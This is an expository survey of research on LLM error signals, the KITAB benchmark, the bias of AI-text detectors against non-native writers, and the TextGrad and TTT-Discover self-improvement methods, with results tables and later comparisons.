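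According to *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), Li and colleagues showed that one can intervene on related signals, a model's internal signs of truthfulness, while it writes. Their method shifts the output of attention heads in directions associated with true answers. It does not increase attention to the constraints, so it leaves the causal question about the SAT Probe open.

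The probe also misses some errors, because the model sometimes attends strongly to the constraints and still gets the answer wrong. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) offers an explanation based on hidden states, an LLM's internal embeddings. These reflect whether the model is drawing on stored knowledge, not whether the answer is true. Detectors therefore work well on answers that have little to do with the question, but struggle when a wrong answer comes from the same recall process as right ones. These errors are more common on popular topics, where users may be least suspicious. If attention behaves the same way, a high SAT Probe score means that the model recalled something about X and Y, but not that the answer is correct.

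The finding that internal signals predict errors has held up. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites later research in which attention patterns strongly indicated whether a model would invent information. However, the standard of proof has risen. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that good results from hidden states don't show that hidden states add anything to signals from the output, such as token probabilities. The last column of the table is an early test of this for attention. Adding attention to confidence improved the score on seven of the ten datasets, left two unchanged and lowered one.

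Someone who uses an LLM through a company's website can't see its attention weights. If the provider reveals token probabilities, the user loses little, because confidence predicted errors about as well as the probe did. If it doesn't, the user can ask the same question several times and look for contradictions. This takes more computation, and a model may give an answer and then label it wrong. Checking the answer against an outside source, where one exists, avoids both problems.

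### KITAB

The same view of questions as constraints led to a test for models whose weights are not public. In *KITAB*, Abdin, Gunasekar and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to list an author's books that met one or two conditions. A typical query asked for all the books by Toni Morrison first published between 1970 and 1980. Other conditions concerned the title's first or last letter, its number of words, or whether it contained the name of a person or city. The dataset has 12,989 queries about 611 authors.

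In the team's three main setups, the model answered the queries from memory, wrote its own list of the author's books and then filtered it, or filtered a complete list it was given.

| Model and condition | Not by the author | By the author but in breach | By the author and correct | Share of correct books found | Whole answer perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, from memory | 26% | 24% | 51% | 24% | 8% |
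| GPT-4, own list first | 33% | 19% | 49% | 26% | 8% |
| GPT-4, complete list given | 0% | 21% | 78% | 70% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, from memory | 20% | 36% | 44% | 16% | 7% |
| GPT-3.5, own list first | 44% | 30% | 26% | 16% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5, complete list given | 0% | 32% | 68% | 47% | 15% |

*Queries with one condition besides the author. The first three percentages divide up the books in an answer.*

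Having GPT-4 list an author's books before filtering them did not help, because 42% of the books it listed were not by that author, and filtering removed only some of them. Giving it a complete list solved that problem, but it still made filtering errors. When it had to find titles ending in a given letter, 69% of the books it returned did not meet the condition, although it was right 80% of the time when judging one title at a time. So a lack of knowledge can't explain all the failures.

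The scoring was lenient, accepting partial titles and word counts that were off by one, but gaps in the book data may have affected up to 5% of GPT-4's queries. The scores come from 2023 models working without search or code, so they don't show what models can do in late 2026.

### AI-text detectors and non-native writers

AI-text detectors are classifiers too, and their mistakes can lead to accusations of cheating. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays written by people. Four authors, including Yuksekgonul, contributed equally, but Weixin Liang led the design, analysis and writing, according to Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025).

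The team tested seven detectors on 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61.2% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, but only 5.2% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

Those 18 essays had unusually low perplexity, a measure of how surprising an LLM finds a text of $n$ tokens:

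$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big).$$

Many detectors treat low perplexity, which means that a language model finds the text predictable, as a sign of AI because LLMs tend to write predictable text. People with a smaller English vocabulary also tend to choose predictable words, so these detectors can mistake their writing for AI. The logarithm of a prompt's perplexity equals its atypicality, as defined in *Beyond Confidence*, divided by the number of tokens.

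To test this explanation, the team had ChatGPT rewrite the TOEFL essays with word choices more like a native speaker's. The rate of AI labels fell from 61.2% to 11.8%, even though an AI had edited the essays. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, their rate rose from 5.2% to 56.7%. This is weaker evidence, because an AI label was no longer plainly wrong after ChatGPT's rewriting.

The comparison between the two groups also has problems because the writers differed in age and task as well as language, and the samples were small. *Style as a Confound* (2026) makes the general point that higher scores for non-native writers may reflect subject matter, the conventions of a discipline or personal habits. Most of the seven detectors also relied on GPT-2, a 2019 model.

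In response to the study, Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words (*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, 2026). OpenAI withdrew its detector in July 2023 because of low accuracy (*AI for scientific integrity*).

A later test on letters to a dermatology journal had different results. Detectors classed 97% to 100% of the original letters as human, according to the summary by Du and Koga (2025) in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*. After ChatGPT had polished the letters, detectors flagged 75% to 85% of them. Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025) add in *Response to “ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection”* that this happened regardless of the authors' language background.

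Du and Koga object that the test treated authors at American institutions as native speakers, though many are not. Published scientists may also write more fluently than people preparing for TOEFL, so the letters don't rule out a bias against weaker writers. But the effect of polishing had reversed. In 2023, Liang and colleagues warned that non-native writers might have to use AI to avoid false accusations. With the detectors in the later test, using AI would have made an accusation more likely.

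## Systems that improve their own answers, 2024–2026

From 2024, Yuksekgonul's main projects used feedback on an answer to improve it, rather than only warn that it was probably wrong. This was in line with the stated aim of self-improving systems. TextGrad uses the feedback to revise text, such as an answer or a prompt, without changing the LLM, while TTT-Discover uses it to update the LLM's weights.

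### TextGrad

Developers train neural networks using gradients, which show how quickly the error would rise if any given weight increased slightly. Backpropagation calculates gradients by working backwards through the network from the error. Many AI systems, however, are chains of calls to LLMs, search engines and other programs. These parts exchange text, so a developer can't calculate a gradient through the whole chain. TextGrad, which Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues released as a preprint in 2024, imitates backpropagation in words.

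It treats the system as a graph in which each node is a piece of text and each arrow leads from the input of a call to its output. Suppose an LLM turns a prompt $p$ and a question into an answer $y$, and a second call turns $y$ into a criticism $L$. TextGrad then asks an LLM how $y$ should change to meet the criticism, and how $p$ should change to produce such a $y$. The team wrote this like the chain rule of calculus:

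$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\circ\frac{\partial y}{\partial p}.$$

Here each "derivative" is a passage of advice, and $\circ$ stands for an LLM call that combines them. A final LLM call, the optimiser, rewrites the prompt or answer to follow the advice.

In an example from the project's tutorial, GPT-4o is told that 25 shirts take one hour to dry in the sun and is asked how long 30 shirts take. It first answers 1.2 hours, as if the shirts dried one after another. If a critic's feedback is that they dry side by side, the optimiser changes the answer to one hour. To improve the prompt instead, TextGrad would pass the feedback one step further back, from the answer to the prompt, where it might become an instruction to check whether things happen at the same time before scaling up the time.

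On a set of hard programming problems from the site LeetCode, GPT-4o solved 36% with TextGrad and 31% with Reflexion, an earlier method in which an LLM reflects on its failed attempts. Reflexion scored lower even though it alone had a worked example to learn from. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, TextGrad raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 51% to 55%, a gain of about eight questions out of 198. TextGrad also took a majority vote over successive versions of each answer, which may explain part of the gain.

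The analogy with gradients is loose. A real gradient is calculated from the function itself, and a small enough step against it lowers the error. An LLM's criticism can be wrong, and a rewrite has no step size, so it may damage parts of the text that were fine. Real derivatives also combine exactly over any number of layers, while advice can become vague as it passes through several LLMs. To guard against harmful changes when optimising prompts, the team tested each new prompt on separate examples and kept it only if the score improved.

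TextGrad's changes to an answer are lost when the next question arrives. Dynamic Cheatsheet (EACL 2026) avoids this by keeping a written memory of useful strategies. GPT-4o's success rate on Game of 24, a puzzle about making 24 from four numbers, rose from about 10% to 99% once the model had saved a short program for solving it. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (Findings of EMNLP 2025), by El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, reports less encouraging results for automated design. A meta agent is an LLM that designs other AI agents, tests them and tries again. It did worse when shown all its earlier designs than when shown none, but building on selected designs helped. The new agents recouped their design cost on only two datasets, and only after more than 15,000 questions.

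### Training for one exceptional answer

Yuksekgonul and colleagues presented TTT-Discover as a spotlight at ICML 2026. It also builds on selected earlier attempts, but it trains the LLM on them as well. A run needs a description of one problem and a program that scores proposed solutions. The LLM proposes solutions, usually by writing code, and their scores serve as rewards. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the LLM's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely, and the LLM tries again.

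Reinforcement learning normally maximises the average reward, because people will use the trained model many times. In a search for a discovery, only the best solution matters, so a model that fails 511 times and breaks the record once has succeeded. Average reward can also give too little weight to a breakthrough. If the fastest known program takes 2,000 microseconds, cutting that to 1,900 may need a new idea but raises a speed-based reward by only about 5%.

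Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore used an *entropic objective*, which gives extra weight to the highest rewards:

$$J_\beta(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\big[e^{\beta R(s,a)}\big]\Big].$$

Here $s$ is a starting solution, $a$ is an attempt by the model $\pi_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, and $R$ is the reward. When $\beta$ is near zero, the objective behaves like the average reward, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the maximum. In training, each of $N$ attempts from the same start receives an advantage, which sets how strongly the update favours or discourages it:

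$$A_i=\frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\beta r_j}}-1.$$

The table compares this with the ordinary approach for four attempts and $\beta=10$.

| Reward | Reward minus the mean | Entropic advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.98 |
| 0.9 | +0.3 | +0.07 |
| 1.0 | +0.4 | +1.91 |

Subtracting the mean gives the two best attempts almost equal weight, whereas the entropic version weights the best attempt about 27 times as heavily as the second best.

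No single $\beta$ worked well throughout. Early in a run, a large value lets a few lucky attempts dominate the update. Later, when the attempts have similar scores, a small value hardly separates them. The team therefore set $\beta$ afresh for each starting solution. If $q_i$ is attempt $i$'s share of the total weight, they chose the $\beta$ for which

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\log(Nq_i)=\log 2.$$

This makes the weighting as concentrated as if half the attempts shared all the weight equally. For the four rewards in the table, it gives a $\beta$ of about 7.7. In the runs, the team also compared each attempt with the average of the others, which increases the advantage of a single standout attempt. A separate penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its original behaviour.

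### Where each attempt starts

If every attempt began from nothing, the LLM would have to produce a record-breaking solution in one go. TTT-Discover instead keeps an archive of up to about 1,000 solutions and asks the LLM to improve on some of them. It chooses those with the highest value of

$$Q(s)+c\,\Delta\,P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+T}}{1+n(s)}.$$

$Q(s)$ is the best reward that any attempt starting from $s$ has achieved, or the reward of $s$ itself if it is untried. $P(s)$ is larger for solutions that rank higher in the archive, and $\Delta$ is the range of rewards in the archive. $T$ is the number of starts so far, $n(s)$ is the number from $s$ or its descendants, and $c$ is a constant. The second term shrinks as a family of solutions gets more use, so the search also tries less-used families.

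The rule adapts PUCT from the game-playing program AlphaZero. TTT-Discover uses the best result from a starting solution, rather than the average result of a move as AlphaZero does. It also avoids choosing a solution and one of its descendants in the same step, which keeps the attempts varied.

A run has 50 steps. Each step makes 64 attempts from each of eight starting solutions, 512 in all, and then updates the weights once. The model is OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, and training changes only a small set of weights added to it. A run costs about $500.

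### What the runs found

Paul Erdős posed the minimum overlap problem in 1955. The goal is to split the numbers from 1 to $2n$ into two groups of equal size, $A$ and $B$, so that the most common difference $a-b$ between a number in $A$ and a number in $B$ occurs as few times as possible. For the numbers 1 to 4, the split {1, 2} and {3, 4} gives the difference −2 twice, while {1, 4} and {2, 3} gives each difference only once. As $n$ grows, the smallest achievable count divided by $n$ approaches a constant whose exact value is unknown.

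Any valid construction proves an upper bound on this constant. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving programs with fixed LLMs, had reached a bound of 0.380924. TTT-Discover lowered it to 0.380876 with an asymmetric construction of 600 steps, whereas AlphaEvolve's was symmetric and had 95.

TTT-Discover's improvement was 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's improvement on the human record, but AlphaEvolve's was tiny. Human mathematicians made a much larger advance, from 0.382002 in 1996 to 0.380927 in 2016, according to the history in *Erdős minimum overlap constant*. The best lower bound is 0.379005, so TTT-Discover closed about 2.5% of the remaining gap.

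Yuksekgonul and colleagues also had the same LLM make 25,600 independent attempts without training. The best attempt reached 0.380906, which already beat AlphaEvolve and accounts for more than a third of the improvement.

| Problem | Better | Best human | Best earlier AI | Plain sampling | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős overlap bound | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
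| First autocorrelation bound | Lower | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation bound | Higher | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul kernel, H100 chip (μs) | Lower | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| TriMul kernel, A100 chip (μs) | Lower | 4,531 | – | 9,220 | 2,198 |
| MLA kernel, MI300X chip (μs) | Lower | 1,654 | – | 2,286 | 1,669 |
| AtCoder contest 39 | Higher | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
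| AtCoder contest 58 (millions) | Higher | 847.67 | 848.37 | 772.43 | 848.41 |

*The MLA row gives the first of three test machines. A dash means that the team listed no earlier AI result.*

TTT-Discover was also tested on two autocorrelation problems, from a related part of mathematics. It set a record on one and fell short of AlphaEvolve on the other.

The strongest results were for GPU kernels, the small programs that do the calculations on AI chips. One kernel was for TriMul, an operation in AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. TTT-Discover's kernel took 1,161 μs on an H100 chip, 15% less than the best human entry in a TriMul competition. On an A100 it took less than half the best human entry's time, although training had timed kernels only on H100s. The competition's organisers found the strategy similar to that of the best human entries but better executed.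 They also warned that the kernel's use of lower-precision numbers could cause instability in full workloads.

On MLA, an operation used by the Chinese company DeepSeek, however, the kernels were slightly slower than the best human entry on all three test machines, though the differences were within measurement error. In the contests run by AtCoder, a Japanese programming site, TTT-Discover beat the previous best by about 0.01% or less. For contest 39, it also started from an earlier AI system's program that would have placed fifth.

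The biology task was to remove noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells. On one test dataset, TTT-Discover scored 0.71, compared with 0.64 for the best established method. But OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, scored 0.70 with the same LLM. Eric Sun of MIT, who reviewed the result, cautioned that better benchmark scores may not lead to new biological insights.

### How much the training contributes

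To find out which parts of the method matter, Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time on the H100 kernel.

| Training | Starting solutions | Best kernel (μs) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic, adjustable $\beta$ | PUCT | 1,203 |
| Entropic, $\beta=2$ | PUCT | 1,484 |
| Average reward | PUCT | 1,986 |
| None | PUCT | 2,061 |
| Entropic, adjustable $\beta$ | Simpler greedy rule | 1,329 |
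| Entropic, adjustable $\beta$ | No reuse | 5,274 |
| None | No reuse | 5,352 |

*These times come from the team's own evaluator, so the full method's figure differs from the official 1,161 μs.*

Reusing solutions made the largest difference, cutting the time from 5,352 μs to 2,061 μs without training. Training without reuse barely reduced the time. With reuse, training on the average reward helped only slightly, while training on the entropic objective with an adjustable $\beta$ cut the time to 1,203 μs. This is good evidence for the entropic objective, but it comes from one problem and apparently one run per setting. The team acknowledged that more tuning might have helped the weaker versions.

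The method also needs rewards that reflect partial progress. If a reward can only be pass or fail and every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. Test-time self-distillation avoids this when failures come with an explanation, such as an error message. The LLM reads the explanation and reassesses its attempt, and training moves its original predictions towards the better-informed ones. Jonas Hübotter, Guestrin and colleagues tested this in the 2026 paper *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. On hard pass-or-fail problems, self-distillation matched the success rate of repeated sampling with about a third as many attempts.

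### Later systems and the records

TTT-Discover no longer holds the Erdős record. In *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), agents that shared their solutions on a public platform lowered the bound to 0.380871. Bianchi and Zou, who had both worked on TTT-Discover, helped create the platform. They credit another system, SimpleTES, with a bound of 0.380868. The agents on the platform also beat the record on the first autocorrelation problem by two millionths. In *EvoDuet*, Jeong, Kang and colleagues (2026) let fixed LLMs search the web as they worked, and beat the best earlier scores on eight of 21 optimisation tasks. Their system did better than SimpleTES on the single-cell task, at about a seventh of the estimated cost.

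The kernel record has been beaten too. Guidance-TTT, which Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Evolving in Thought Space*, produced an H100 kernel that runs in 1,129 μs, one microsecond slower than the best comparable public entry. Guidance-TTT also scored 850.08 million on AtCoder contest 58. It trains only a small LLM, which suggests changes to a solution, while a larger fixed LLM writes the code. This is cheaper than training the larger LLM, and a good suggestion is less likely to be lost among the details of a long program.

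In a test on packing irregular shapes, with gpt-oss-120b writing the code, training the small model cost about 58% less than training gpt-oss-120b itself, and the scores were similar (83.19 and 83.72). Guidance-TTT reached 91.89 with a different fixed model, GLM-5.2, so its lead over TTT-Discover on that task seems to come mostly from the model that writes the code.

Other researchers have questioned whether the weights need to change. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, repeatedly asked an LLM with fixed weights to edit the best program so far. With gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller model than TTT-Discover's, they reached an Erdős bound of 0.380882. They also tried evolution strategies, which test random changes to the weights and move towards those that score well. On a circle-packing problem, this raised the average score but lowered the best one. A version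 that favoured the highest rewards did no better on the Erdős problem, though it did not use TTT-Discover's training method.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a closer comparison in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*. They kept TTT-Discover's search but replaced the weight updates with written notes, similar to those in Dynamic Cheatsheet. Some notes record practical lessons, and others record ideas that raised a score. With gpt-oss-120b, this method gave an Erdős bound of 0.380862 and beat the published TTT-Discover scores on both autocorrelation problems. With a smaller model, it needed only about a sixth of the computation. Combining notes with training did worse than either alone on the two problems tested.

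Liu and colleagues took TTT-Discover's scores from the original paper instead of running it again. Their run with neither notes nor training reached 0.380945, worse than the 0.380906 that Yuksekgonul and colleagues got from plain sampling. Chance and differences in setup may explain some of these small gaps. Liu and colleagues also did not test kernels, where training had its clearest benefit. Even so, their results weaken the case that an LLM must change its weights to learn from its attempts.

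### Whether P ≠ NP needs test-time training

Yuksekgonul has made a much broader argument for changing the weights, saying in VentureBeat's *TTT-Discover optimizes GPU kernels 2x faster than human experts* that "thinking models", which reason at length before answering, couldn't prove P ≠ NP without test-time training. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that for some problems, a computer can check a solution quickly but can't find one quickly. Yuksekgonul compared such training with Andrew Wiles's seven years of work on Fermat's Last Theorem, when Wiles was "continuously learning from his own failures".

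The comparison is partly persuasive. An LLM with fixed weights can use only the failures that fit in the text it reads, and years of work may produce an understanding that is hard to write down. But Wiles could also keep notes, and the results of Liu and colleagues suggest that notes can provide much of the same benefit, at least on problems with a numerical score. A proof of P ≠ NP has no obvious score for partial progress, so TTT-Discover in its published form could learn little from failed attempts at one.

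Recent AI proofs are relevant but don't settle the matter. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) collects 68 difficult problems that were open in August 2026, and 17 now have solutions, with or without AI. For solutions from its own attempts, Epoch AI names the model and sometimes publishes a full transcript. These attempts used models that others had already trained, so they probably didn't change the weights. If a solver hasn't published the method, the solution isn't evidence either way.

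OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* presents a harder case for Yuksekgonul's argument. The model's construction drew on algebraic number theory, a very different field, and VentureBeat thought a fixed model would probably fail to make that kind of leap. OpenAI then measured how often its models succeeded with different amounts of test-time compute. Test-time compute usually means longer reasoning or more attempts with fixed weights, but it can also include test-time training. The disproof counts against the argument only if the weights stayed fixed, and even then, proving P ≠ NP might require more than this result did.
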